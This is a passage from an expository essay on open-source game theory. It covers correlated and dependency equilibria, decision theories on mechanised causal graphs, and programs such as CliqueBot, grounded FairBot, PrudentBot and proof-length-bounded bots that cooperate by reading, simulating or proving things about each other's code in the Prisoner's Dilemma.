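correlated:  Σ_b u(a, b) · p(b | a)  ≥  Σ_b u(a′, b) · p(b | a)
dependency:  Σ_b u(a, b) · p(b | a)  ≥  Σ_b u(a′, b) · p(b | a′)
```

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Row is told to cooperate, it does better by defecting, whatever Column has been told. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium.

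Critics object to the belief expressed by p(b | a′). As Spohn and colleagues report, social psychologists call people's tendency to expect others to choose as they do the "false consensus effect", and the economists Daley and Sadowski call it magical thinking and a cognitive error. Spohn and colleagues reply that this criticism confuses correlation with causation, since Row can treat its own choice as evidence about Column's without believing that it influences Column's.

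I think a harder problem is Row's knowledge of its own mind.

The common cause affects each player's action through that player's beliefs and desires. If Row already knows its own state of mind, its action seems to tell it nothing more about Column, just as a barometer adds nothing for someone who has already measured the air pressure. Spohn and colleagues consider a related worry and answer that p describes an outside observer's view, and that awareness of one's own state isn't ordinary information. That answer seems incomplete. An observer may use p to predict the game, but Row has to choose and needs a reason to ignore something it knows.

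The players must also both know p, which is a strong assumption, although the usual justification of Nash equilibrium requires a similar one. Spohn and colleagues suggest that players could instead estimate p by recording how often each pair of actions has occurred together, rather than counting only the other player's actions. If beliefs revised this way converge, they converge to a dependency equilibrium, but convergence is not guaranteed.

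### One layer for actions and another for rules

A joint distribution shows how strongly two choices are linked but not by what route, which a causal graph can show. In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B means that changing A from outside can change B. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) draw games as two-layer graphs called mechanised games. The lower layer contains chance events, actions and payoffs. The upper layer contains the rule that governs each of these, with an arrow from the rule to the item it governs. The rule for an action, called a decision rule, is a policy (possibly a randomised one) and not an algorithm, so two programs with the same policy look the same in the graph.

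In their main example, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm then decides whether to hire the worker. In the lower layer, arrows run from the worker's temperament to the worker's decision, and from that decision to the firm's. No arrow runs from temperament to the firm's decision, because the firm sees only the worker's education. In the upper layer, arrows run both ways between the worker's rule and the firm's rule, because each player wants the best rule given the other's.

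Suppose half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. In one equilibrium, no worker goes to university, and the firm hires applicants without degrees and would reject any graduate.

If the worker is forced to attend after both players have settled on their rules, the firm sees a degree and rejects the worker, who loses 1.5 on average. If the worker's rule instead becomes "always go" before the firm chooses its own rule, and the firm knows this, the firm gains 0.5 on average by hiring graduates and loses 0.5 by rejecting them. It therefore hires them, and the worker gets 3.5 on average. The worker goes to university in both cases, but forcing the action affects the firm only through the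 arrow between the actions, while changing the rule also affects it through the arrow between the rules.

The same kind of diagram distinguishes the opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For Hume's second farmer, an arrow runs from the first farmer's action to his own. No arrow runs from Row's action to Y's, but one runs from Row's rule to the rule that fixes Y's action. X has neither arrow. But in the worker's case, the arrows between the rules come from ordinary strategic reasoning, not from reading anyone's code. The theorist has to specify how the players choose their rules before drawing those arrows.

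### Three decision theories on the same graph

Even with a complete graph, an agent has to decide which connections count when it evaluates an option. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use two-layer graphs to state how three decision theories answer this. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's rule influences both its decision and the mechanism behind the prediction. The decision and the prediction both affect the payoff, but neither causes the other. The theories differ in what they calculate, where "do" means setting something from outside:

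```
causal:      E[ payoff | do(decision), observations ]
evidential:  E[ payoff | decision, observations ]
functional:  E[ payoff | do(rule) ]
```

A causal decision theorist sets the decision, which cuts the arrow from the rule to it. The decision then carries no information about the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes. An evidential decision theorist treats the decision as evidence about the rule, and hence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking box 2 alone is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent takes box 2 alone. A functional decision theorist sets the rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction, and also takes box 2 alone.

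*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) says that a causal agent varies a physical fact, how her body behaves, while a functional agent varies a logical fact, how her decision function behaves. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with the same source code. In a physical graph, the shared code is a common cause of both players' rules, and changing the rule in one machine does not affect the other machine. In a logical graph, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the twin's, because changing what the code does changes it wherever the code runs.

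MacDermott and colleagues combine each theory with updating on observations or with ignoring them, which gives six theories. They add a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor fills box 2 only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave box 1 behind:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | box 2 alone | both boxes | cooperate |
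| Causal | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Functional, with updating | box 2 alone | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | box 2 alone | box 2 alone | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | box 2 alone | box 2 alone | defect |
| Functional (updateless) | box 2 alone | box 2 alone | cooperate |

Followers of the updateless causal theory choose a whole policy instead of a single action. They therefore leave box 1 behind, but they still defect against a twin. To cooperate with a twin, an agent must also take into account the connection through their shared code, either as evidence or as logical influence.

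Agents that follow different theories also need different knowledge. An evidential agent can learn what it needs from records of similar agents. A causal agent needs something like an experiment that assigns actions at random, in a way that the predictor can't foresee. MacDermott and colleagues know of no procedure, even in principle, by which a functional agent could learn what would happen if its algorithm returned something else. They think updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute. For an ambient dependence between simple programs, a proof can sometimes supply this knowledge.

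Spohn and colleagues say that their dependency equilibria fit naturally with evidential decision theory, as Nash equilibria fit with causal decision theory. They hope their common-cause explanation will also satisfy causal decision theorists. The twin case makes that doubtful, because the causal agent in it knows all about the common cause and still defects.

### Players who may give themselves away

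*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) departs less from standard game theory. Game theorists usually assume that players are opaque, meaning that one player's change of strategy doesn't affect the others' strategies. A translucent player believes that the others might notice her change and respond, perhaps because her expression reveals it.

Capraro and Halpern's *Translucent Players* (2016) represents the belief as the probability α that the other player detects a switch. Suppose that both players plan to cooperate and that Column would defect if it detected Row switching to defection. Switching then gives Row an average of α + 5(1 − α) = 5 − 4α, so Row keeps cooperating if α is at least one half. This threshold is lower than the 5/7 that Row needed against an error-prone Y, because Column never wrongly detects a switch when Row sticks to the plan.

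Column's reaction also has to be rational. Halpern and Pass require every player to believe that the others would remain rational even if she switched, and to believe that they believe the same of each other, and so on. Defecting against a known defector meets this requirement. Cooperating with a known cooperator is harder to justify, so translucency can give a player a reason to keep a plan to cooperate but no obvious reason to abandon a plan to defect. The link here is also causal, although the cause of Column's action is Row's change of plan rather than Row's action. Binmore's objection therefore applies in full, since α is close to zero for a good liar.

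### Agents that have to predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) starts from learning agents. It extends AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, to agents that predict their own future actions as well as what they will observe, so they are uncertain about themselves as part of the world. This lets them reason about others who run similar algorithms. The paper derives forms of cooperation that agents who model themselves as separate from the world can't reach.

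Self-prediction is one answer to the problem about Row's knowledge of its own mind, because an agent that doesn't yet know what it will do can still learn something from its own action. The strongest results concern idealised agents that start from a Solomonoff prior, which spreads probability over all computable hypotheses and favours simpler ones. No real machine can compute that prior, so the results show how a belief in linked choices could arise, but not that any existing system has one.

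### What each account takes for granted

The accounts locate the link in different places, and so they disagree about what would break it:

| | Source of the link | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated equilibrium | signals from a mediator | a mediator who stays silent |
| Dependency equilibrium | states of mind that shaped each other | players who formed their beliefs separately |
| Mechanised game | rules chosen in response to each other | a change of rule that the other player never learns of |
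| Functional decision theory | one algorithm running in several places | an opponent whose algorithm returns something else |
| Translucent players | visible signs of a change of plan | a straight face |
| Self-predicting agents | similar algorithms | an opponent that works differently |

Game theory can describe linked choices, but in most of these accounts the theorist assumes the link and represents it as p, α or an arrow between two rules. In a program game, the players can look for the link in each other's code.

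## How can a program respond to another program by reading or running it?

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and returns an action in an ordinary game, the base game. If Row submits program r and Column submits program c, Row's payoff is

```
U_row(r, c) = u_row( r(c), c(r) )
```

Here r(c) is the action that r returns when it receives c's code, and u_row is Row's payoff in the base game. If the programs choose at random, U_row is the average of u_row. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, where the strategies are programs.

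This definition comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988) and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) with earlier versions of the basic idea. (This Howard is not the Nigel Howard of the metagames.) Howard showed that a program can recognise itself. According to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013), he wrote a BASIC program that prints "Same Program" if its input matches its own text exactly and "Different Program" otherwise.

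The formula for U_row is defined only if both programs return an action. Tennenholtz guarantees this by using a language without loops, in which every program stops. In an ordinary programming language, the theorist has to either exclude programs that run forever or assign them a default action, such as defecting.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all obtained cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with essentially the same program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call it CliqueBot:

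```
def clique_bot(their_code):
    if their_code == MY_CODE:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The rules of the game may give a program its own text as `MY_CODE`. If they don't, the programmer can use a known trick for writing programs that reproduce their own source code.

Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. Each finds its own text in the other's code and cooperates, so both players get 3. If Row submits any other text while Column keeps CliqueBot, Column's program defects, and Row gets 1 if its program defects or 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 3, so Row does worse by switching, and the same argument applies to Column. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so players who could cooperate by program won't necessarily do so.

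CliqueBot's condition refers to the other program, not to the action that program returns. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) show why this matters in *A commitment folk theorem*, using the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of selling prices fits both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. If each promise instead refers to the other shop's advertised price, both shops sell at $450.

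In another of their examples, two divorcing spouses face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who never cooperates, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know each other's types. It is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, who then cooperate. A flexible lawyer works like CliqueBot, but recognises a type of person rather than a string of characters.

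### How much the copy check can enforce

A copy check can be used for plans other than mutual cooperation. If the programs match, the program can play its part in any agreed plan, and if they don't, it can play whatever hurts the other player most. This punishment is limited by the other player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff an opponent can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, because a player facing a defector can also defect.

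Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can yield a pair of payoffs if and only if the players can reach that pair by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and neither gets less than its minimax payoff. Economists call such results folk theorems, after a similar one for repeated games. Tennenholtz's program checks which player it is acting for, so the same text can assign Row and Column different strategies.

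The players' parts in a plan can be very unequal. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives the example of a plan in which one player cooperates 60 per cent of the time and the other always cooperates. With the payoffs used here, the first gets 3.8 on average and the second gets 1.8. The second player accepts this because submitting any other program would bring it at most 1. In the most one-sided plan, Row cooperates only a third of the time while Column always cooperates, so Row gets 13/3 (about 4.33) on average and Column gets exactly 1.

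Tennenholtz's result leaves out payoffs that require the players to coordinate their randomness. In one of Kalai and colleagues' games, each player fights or gives way. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Players who randomise independently and have equal expected payoffs can average at most 3.125 each, because they sometimes both fight or both give way. If they used a shared coin flip to decide who fights, they could average 5 each.

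Kalai and colleagues show that conditional commitments can achieve this too, and they prove a folk theorem for two-player games that covers all such coordinated plans. Their method uses a jointly controlled lottery. In a simple version, each player picks a program containing a random 0 or 1. If the two numbers match, Row fights and Column gives way, and if they differ, the players swap roles. Neither player can bias the result alone, since the other's number is random. A player can also choose not to commit, and the other player's program then can't detect which action that player has chosen.

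### An extra space

CliqueBot depends on an exact match, and programmers who work separately rarely produce identical files. Suppose Row and Column both submit CliqueBot, but Column's version has one extra space. Each program finds that the other's text differs from its own and defects. Both players get 1, although both wanted to cooperate and wrote the same instructions. Howard had already noticed this problem.

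Comparing what the programs do instead of how they are written doesn't solve this problem. Row's program cooperates with the version without the space, and Column's cooperates with the version that has it, so the two programs have different policies, and even an infallible comparison of policies would show that they differ. Filan raises the same difficulty about two differently worded CliqueBots.

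Column can write a program with the same policy as Row's CliqueBot, meaning that it treats every opponent the same way. The program stores the text of Row's CliqueBot and cooperates only with programs identical to that text. But its own text is different, so Row's CliqueBot defects against it. Column's program cooperates, and Column gets 0.

Since no general procedure can compare two programs' policies, van der Hoek and colleagues restrict programs to a language of decision trees, in which a program can test whether the other player will cooperate. An outcome is coherent if the conditions in each player's program justify all of that player's actions. Mutual cooperation can then be coherent even between programs with different texts. Checking whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

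### Is it unfair to respond to the code itself?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare decision theories by how well their followers do, but only on fair problems, where an agent's outcome may depend on what it does or would do but not on its code as such. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent would take. Filan gives an unfair example, in which someone works out which decision theory an agent uses, punches the agent if it uses one particular theory, and otherwise pays it $1 million. Such an example can be built to make any theory look bad, so it can't be used to rank them.

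CliqueBot fails the test too. It cooperates with its own copy and defects against Column's rewritten program, although both have the same policy.

But the fairness condition governs which problems count when a philosopher compares theories. It isn't a rule of the program game, so an opponent has no reason to follow it unless doing so raises its own payoff. Even if CliqueBot is unfair, a player who faces it gets 3 by submitting CliqueBot's exact text and at most 1 by submitting any other program, however well that program would behave.

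Whether a fair program outscores a CliqueBot depends on the other players' programs. Suppose a share s of the possible opponents submit one particular CliqueBot, and the rest submit fair programs, which cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them, however the code is written. A player who submits the same CliqueBot gets 3 against its copies and 1 against everyone else, for an average of 1 + 2s. A player who submits a fair program averages 3 − 2s. The fair program therefore does better when less than half of the opponents submit the CliqueBot, and worse when more than half do. Players who can agree on a text beforehand may have little use for fairness, but those who write their programs separately have a strong reason to respond to behaviour.

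Oesterheld told Filan that most people would want a decision problem to depend on behaviour, although he doubts this condition is sufficient. Similarly, researchers have an intuitive idea of robustness in program games, and can name programs that do better than CliqueBot, but they haven't built robustness into a definition of equilibrium.

### Running the opponent

A program can respond to behaviour by running its opponent and copying the result:

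```
def mirror(their_program):
    return their_program(mirror)
```

If only Column submits this program, Row has the same choice between 3 and 1 as against Y. If both players submit it, Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, and so on, so neither ever returns an action.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the regress with a small probability ε of cooperating without running anything. He calls the result ε-grounded FairBot:

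```
def grounded_fairbot(their_program):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "cooperate"
    return their_program(grounded_fairbot)
```

When two copies meet, each call ends the chain with probability ε. Let N be the average number of calls. The first call always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another in the same position, so N = 1 + (1 − ε)N. This gives N = 1/ε, or 100 calls if ε is 0.01. The last call returns "cooperate", and each earlier call passes that answer back unchanged, so the two copies cooperate every time.

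Oesterheld compares the program to Tit for Tat. Cooperating without simulating the opponent corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and copying the simulated action corresponds to a later round, though the players meet only once. Filan finds it wasteful for the programs to simulate each other a hundred times when the answer was never in doubt. Oesterheld largely agrees and suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the calls.

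Grounded FairBot needs the opponent's code only to run it, so extra spaces make no difference, nor does any other change that leaves the opponent's action against grounded FairBot the same. Oesterheld showed that grounded FairBot also cooperates with FairBots that search for proofs. By contrast, CliqueBot and those FairBots defect against each other.

### Does it pay to defect against grounded FairBot?

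Suppose Column submits grounded FairBot and Row submits a program that defects against it with probability q. Row's program receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game, so it defects with probability q in both. But each run makes its own random choice, so the simulated action and the real one may differ.

Column's program defects only if it runs Row's program and gets a defection. It therefore cooperates with probability a = 1 − (1 − ε)q. Row's average payoff is

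```
(1 − q)·3a + q·(5a + 1·(1 − a))  =  3 + q·[ (3ε − 1) − (1 − ε)q ]
```

Row gains from defecting only if the expression in square brackets is positive. If ε is at most 1/3, this never happens, whatever q is. If ε is larger than 1/3, a small enough q brings a gain. Some values:

| | Row defects 10% of the time | Row always defects |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 2.92 | 1.40 |
| ε = 0.4 | 3.01 | 2.60 |

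With ε at 0.4, Row still loses 0.4 by always defecting but gains slightly by defecting occasionally, because an occasional defector often cooperates in the simulation and then defects in the real game.

The limit of 1/3 depends on these payoffs. In Oesterheld's version of the game, defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 4 instead of 5, and the equilibrium holds for any ε up to 2/3. Either limit is easy to meet, because a smaller ε only makes the programs run longer.

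Grounded FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 where Danielson's reciprocal cooperation would defect and get 5. Oesterheld thinks this is difficult to fix and may not always be a mistake. A strategic opponent could pick its program at random from a sequence in which the first always cooperates and each later one cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. A program that defects against the first may be inside a simulation run by the second, which will then defect in the real game.

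Whether to exploit an apparent unconditional cooperator depends on how it came to be the player's opponent. Filan objects that most things in the world are more like a water bottle than a strategist, and nobody should cooperate with a water bottle on the chance that someone is simulating the encounter. The ladder argument applies only if the player has some reason to think that another strategist chose the program.

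### More players, and randomness that they share

The method fails with three players. A program that simulates both opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and each of those does the same. If ε is below one half, the number keeps growing on average. Simulating one opponent at random avoids this growth but can hide who is to blame. If the simulated opponent defects, it may only be punishing the third player, which defected when that opponent simulated it.

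Cooper and colleagues keep programs from simulating each other forever by giving each one a "time step", which it finds by counting how many numbers in a random sequence come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, itself included, on shortened versions of the sequence, which put them at earlier steps. A program at step 5 can therefore start simulations at most five levels deep. The programs almost surely stop, but they can run so many simulations that the average running time is infinite for small ε. Most of these simulations are duplicates, and storing their results makes the average finite.

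The results of simulation depend on whether all programs read the same random sequence. If they do, simulation achieves a full folk theorem. The players can sustain in equilibrium any payoffs they could reach by randomising together, provided each gets strictly more than its minimax payoff. If each program has only its own random numbers, some of these equilibria disappear.

Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate takes 14 and leaves them nothing. If pirate 1 defects, the others can stop this only if both hire lawyers, and then everyone gets 9. With shared randomness, the two honest pirates' programs are at the same step and have the same simulated history, so they can hire lawyers together.

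Without it, pirate 1 can defect with probability 3/4 so that each of the other two notices, independently, with probability at most 3/4. Both then hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. If they do so as often as they can, pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66, still more than the 10 from honest play.

More elaborate simulation doesn't help the honest pirates. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, provided that they halt no matter what actions the others return. Such programs can detect a deviation only from a later step than the one where it happens. Let t be the last step that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects from there on. To deter this, pirate 2 must reach step t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect from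 step t + 1 on, and to deter that, pirate 1 would have to reach step t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which is impossible because t is the last step it reaches with that probability.

Copy-checking programs avoid this problem because both other pirates can see a changed text at the same time, but they are fragile in the same way as CliqueBot. Simulation without shared randomness still supports a folk theorem in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 has this form, but the version with 5, 3, 1 and 0 does not, although grounded FairBots cooperate in both.

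The number of simulations can matter even with two players. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player, which doubles it to $6. The second player then keeps all $6 or returns $4. Suppose the first player's program runs the second's once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4. A second player who always returns $4 gets $2, but one who keeps everything a quarter of the time, at random, averages $2.25, so always returning $4 isn't an equilibrium strategy. If the first player's program runs the second's twice and requires $4 both times, keeping everything a quarter of the time averages only about $1.69, and no other frequency averages more than $2. When the paper appeared, researchers still didn't know which payoffs simulation can support in general without shared randomness.

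### Many equilibria and no forecast

The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, so the theory makes a definite prediction. The program game has infinitely many equilibria, including ones that give each player 3, ones that give each player 1, and the plan that gives Row 13/3 and Column 1. Oesterheld told Filan that "almost everything can happen". If two players can read each other's code, the theory excludes only results in which some player gets less than it could secure for itself, so it doesn't predict that they will cooperate.

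Players may also fail to reach any of the better equilibria. Suppose Row submits the copy-checking program that favours Row, and Column submits the one that favours Column. Either program would form an equilibrium if both players submitted it. Here, each program reads the other's code and detects that it differs from its own. Neither has a way to resolve the disagreement, so both punish the mismatch and each player gets 1.

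Predicting the outcome therefore requires information from outside the game, such as whether the players talked beforehand or what programs people in their position usually write. If both players are known to choose among grounded FairBots with small ε, mutual cooperation is a safe prediction, even if their values of ε differ. But this knowledge about the programmers can't be derived from the payoffs or from the right to read code.

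## How can a program respond to what it can prove about another program?

Two programs that simulate each other can run forever. Grounded FairBot avoids this by sometimes cooperating at random, without simulating its opponent. A program can instead search for a mathematical proof of what its opponent will do. Two such programs also seem to get stuck, since each needs a proof about the other, but a theorem of logic solves this problem without any random moves.

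### Proofs about programs

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. Peano Arithmetic is a standard formal system whose statements are about whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and a logician can assign a number to every string. Peano Arithmetic can therefore express, as a claim about numbers, that one program cooperates with another or that some statement has a proof.

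Write □P for "P has a proof". A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Anyone who thinks that Peano Arithmetic is sound will accept □P → P, "if P has a proof, then P", for every statement P. Peano Arithmetic itself can prove this only in special cases, which the logician Martin Löb identified in 1955:

```
if the system proves    □P → P,
then the system proves  P
```

If Peano Arithmetic could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in Peano Arithmetic, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. So if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that it will never derive 0 = 1. This is Kurt Gödel's result that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

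Löb's theorem has a more encouraging use when a proof of P would bring P about. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) recall a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure whose success depends on the patient's belief in it. Smullyan argued from the theorem that the cure is bound to work.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "if this sentence has a proof, then P". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences in arithmetic. Suppose the system proves □P → P.

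1. If Ψ has a proof, the system can check that proof, so it can also prove "Ψ has a proof". From this and Ψ it derives P. So if Ψ has a proof, P has one too.
2. If P has a proof, then P, by assumption. So if Ψ has a proof, then P.
3. The last sentence of step 2 is Ψ itself, and the system has just derived it. So Ψ has a proof.
4. By step 2, P.

### Two programs that each wait for a proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, apply this to a program they call FairBot:

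```
def fairbot(their_code):
    if provable("their program cooperates with fairbot"):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Here `provable` stands for a search through all proofs in Peano Arithmetic, however long. This FairBot cooperates exactly when a proof exists. If none exists, the search never ends, so this FairBot is a mathematical definition and not yet a program that anyone could run.

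When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation seems to fit their definitions, but so does mutual defection. If both defect, there should be no proof that either cooperates, and so both are right to defect. Slepnev, whose proof search chose between Newcomb's boxes, was the first to show that they cooperate. To make clear that the argument doesn't depend on the two programs being copies, Barasz and colleagues treat them as separately written. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". Peano Arithmetic proves each of these lines:

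```
1.  (□A → B)  and  (□B → A)
2.  (□A and □B)  →  (A and B)
3.  □(A and B)   →  (□A and □B)
4.  □(A and B)   →  (A and B)
5.  A and B
```

Line 1 follows from the code, since each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other one does. Line 2 combines the two halves of line 1, so if A and B both have proofs, both programs cooperate. Line 3 holds because a proof of "A and B" can be extended in one step to a proof of A, and likewise to a proof of B. Line 4 chains lines 3 and 2 to show that if there is a proof of mutual cooperation, both programs cooperate. This has the form □P → P, where P is "A and B", so Löb's theorem gives line 5.

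Neither FairBot has to wait for the other's search to end, because the five lines don't follow either search step by step. They use one fact about each program, that it cooperates if a suitable proof exists. The same argument doesn't work for mutual defection because FairBot searches only for proofs of cooperation. The code therefore supplies no version of line 1 for defection, and Peano Arithmetic can't prove one. Together with line 5, such a line would let Peano Arithmetic prove that no proof of defection exists, and hence prove its own consistency.

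FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, which Barasz and colleagues call being unexploitable. It cooperates only if there is a proof in Peano Arithmetic that its opponent cooperates, and if Peano Arithmetic is sound, any such proof is correct. With the payoffs used here, an opponent of FairBot therefore gets at most 3, not 5. Another FairBot gets 3, so two FairBots are in program equilibrium.

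A program can exploit FairBot if FairBot's proof system is unsound. Suppose a FairBot searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. The resulting system is still consistent, and this FairBot still cooperates with an ordinary one. But a program that cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves 0 = 1, and defects otherwise, can exploit it. That program always defects, but the false axiom implies that it cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

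### Checking how the opponent treats a defector

Like grounded FairBot, this FairBot gets only 3 against an unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues count this as a flaw, for much the same reason that Filan saw no point in cooperating with a water bottle. They imagine someone with a cold who can stay at home or go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate into a form that puts its host in hospital and might cause an outbreak there, but it almost certainly won't. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates by not mutating, but nobody would cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

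The alternative, PrudentBot, makes a second check. DefectBot always defects, and CooperateBot always cooperates.

```
def prudentbot(their_code):
    if (provable("their program cooperates with prudentbot")
            and provable_plus("their program defects against DefectBot")):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The function `provable_plus` searches for proofs in a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. This axiom is needed, for example, to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so if Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would contain a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent,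 which Peano Arithmetic can't prove itself. A PrudentBot that used the same system for both checks could not cooperate with its own copy.

The following table gives the outcomes, with the payoff of the program in the left-hand column:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | both cooperate, 3 | both defect, 1 | both cooperate, 3 | both cooperate, 3 |
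| PrudentBot | only CooperateBot cooperates, 5 | both defect, 1 | both cooperate, 3 | both cooperate, 3 |

When PrudentBot plays FairBot, its second check succeeds, and because a successful check is a finite calculation, Peano Arithmetic can prove that it succeeds. Each program then cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. This is line 1 again, so the earlier argument applies. The same reasoning covers two PrudentBots.

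CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate with PrudentBot, but PrudentBot cooperates only with FairBot. Its choice therefore depends on their policies, specifically on what each would do against DefectBot, which isn't taking part in the game. CooperateBot corresponds to the opponent called X at the start, and FairBot to Y, so PrudentBot makes the best reply to each, which no rule based on a record of cooperation could do.

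Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this family must consider how its opponent acts towards a third program if it is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Suppose a program considers only how its opponent acts towards it. If Peano Arithmetic proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. CooperateBot provably cooperates too, so the program's condition has the same truth value against both opponents and it takes the same action.

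PrudentBot still checks only one other entry in its opponent's policy, and that entry can mislead it. For example, a program that defects only against the exact text of DefectBot passes both checks, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 3, when it would have got 5 by defecting. PrudentBot's caution can also hurt it. TrollBot, an example from the paper, defects against PrudentBot because it cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. No program does best against every opponent, because for any program there is an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others.

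### Renamed variables and unprovable cooperators

Suppose Column takes FairBot's code, renames every variable and adds an extra space. FairBot still cooperates with the result, whereas CliqueBot would defect against it. Line 1 of the proof requires only that the other program cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot does, and these changes leave that true and easy to prove. The two programs can even be written in different programming languages.

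Barasz and colleagues define a class of programs called modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on which statements are provable about its opponent's actions, either towards the agent itself or towards simpler modal agents. They prove that if Peano Arithmetic proves that two opponents act alike against everyone, it also proves that a modal agent treats them alike. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not.

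Two programs can be alike without being provably alike, though. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, a player that cooperates if Peano Arithmetic is consistent and defects otherwise has the same policy as CooperateBot. But Peano Arithmetic can't prove that this player cooperates, so FairBot defects against it. A proof-based program responds to what its proof system can prove about its opponent's policy, and this is harder to prove from some descriptions of a policy than from others.

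### A limit on the length of proofs

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch and colleagues study two programs that consider only proofs of at most k characters. The names are short for "defect unless proof of cooperation" and "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
def dupoc(their_code):
    if proof_within(k, "their program cooperates with dupoc"):
        return "cooperate"
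    return "defect"

def cupod(their_code):
    if proof_within(k, "their program defects against cupod"):
        return "defect"
    return "cooperate"
```

DUPOC is FairBot with a limit on proof length. The size of such a limit can decide the outcome. A CUPOD with k = 10 cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters. With k at a billion characters, roughly 200,000 pages of text, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

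If the proof system is sound, DUPOC never cooperates with a defector and CUPOD never defects against a cooperator. CUPOD therefore looks more generous, and it is natural to expect that two CUPODs cooperate while two DUPOCs defect. One might reason that for a DUPOC to prove that its copy cooperates, it must prove that the copy finds a proof, which requires proving that the copy proves that the first program finds a proof, and so on. By this reasoning, no finite proof can contain every step, so both searches fail and both programs defect by default. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95 per cent predicted defection.

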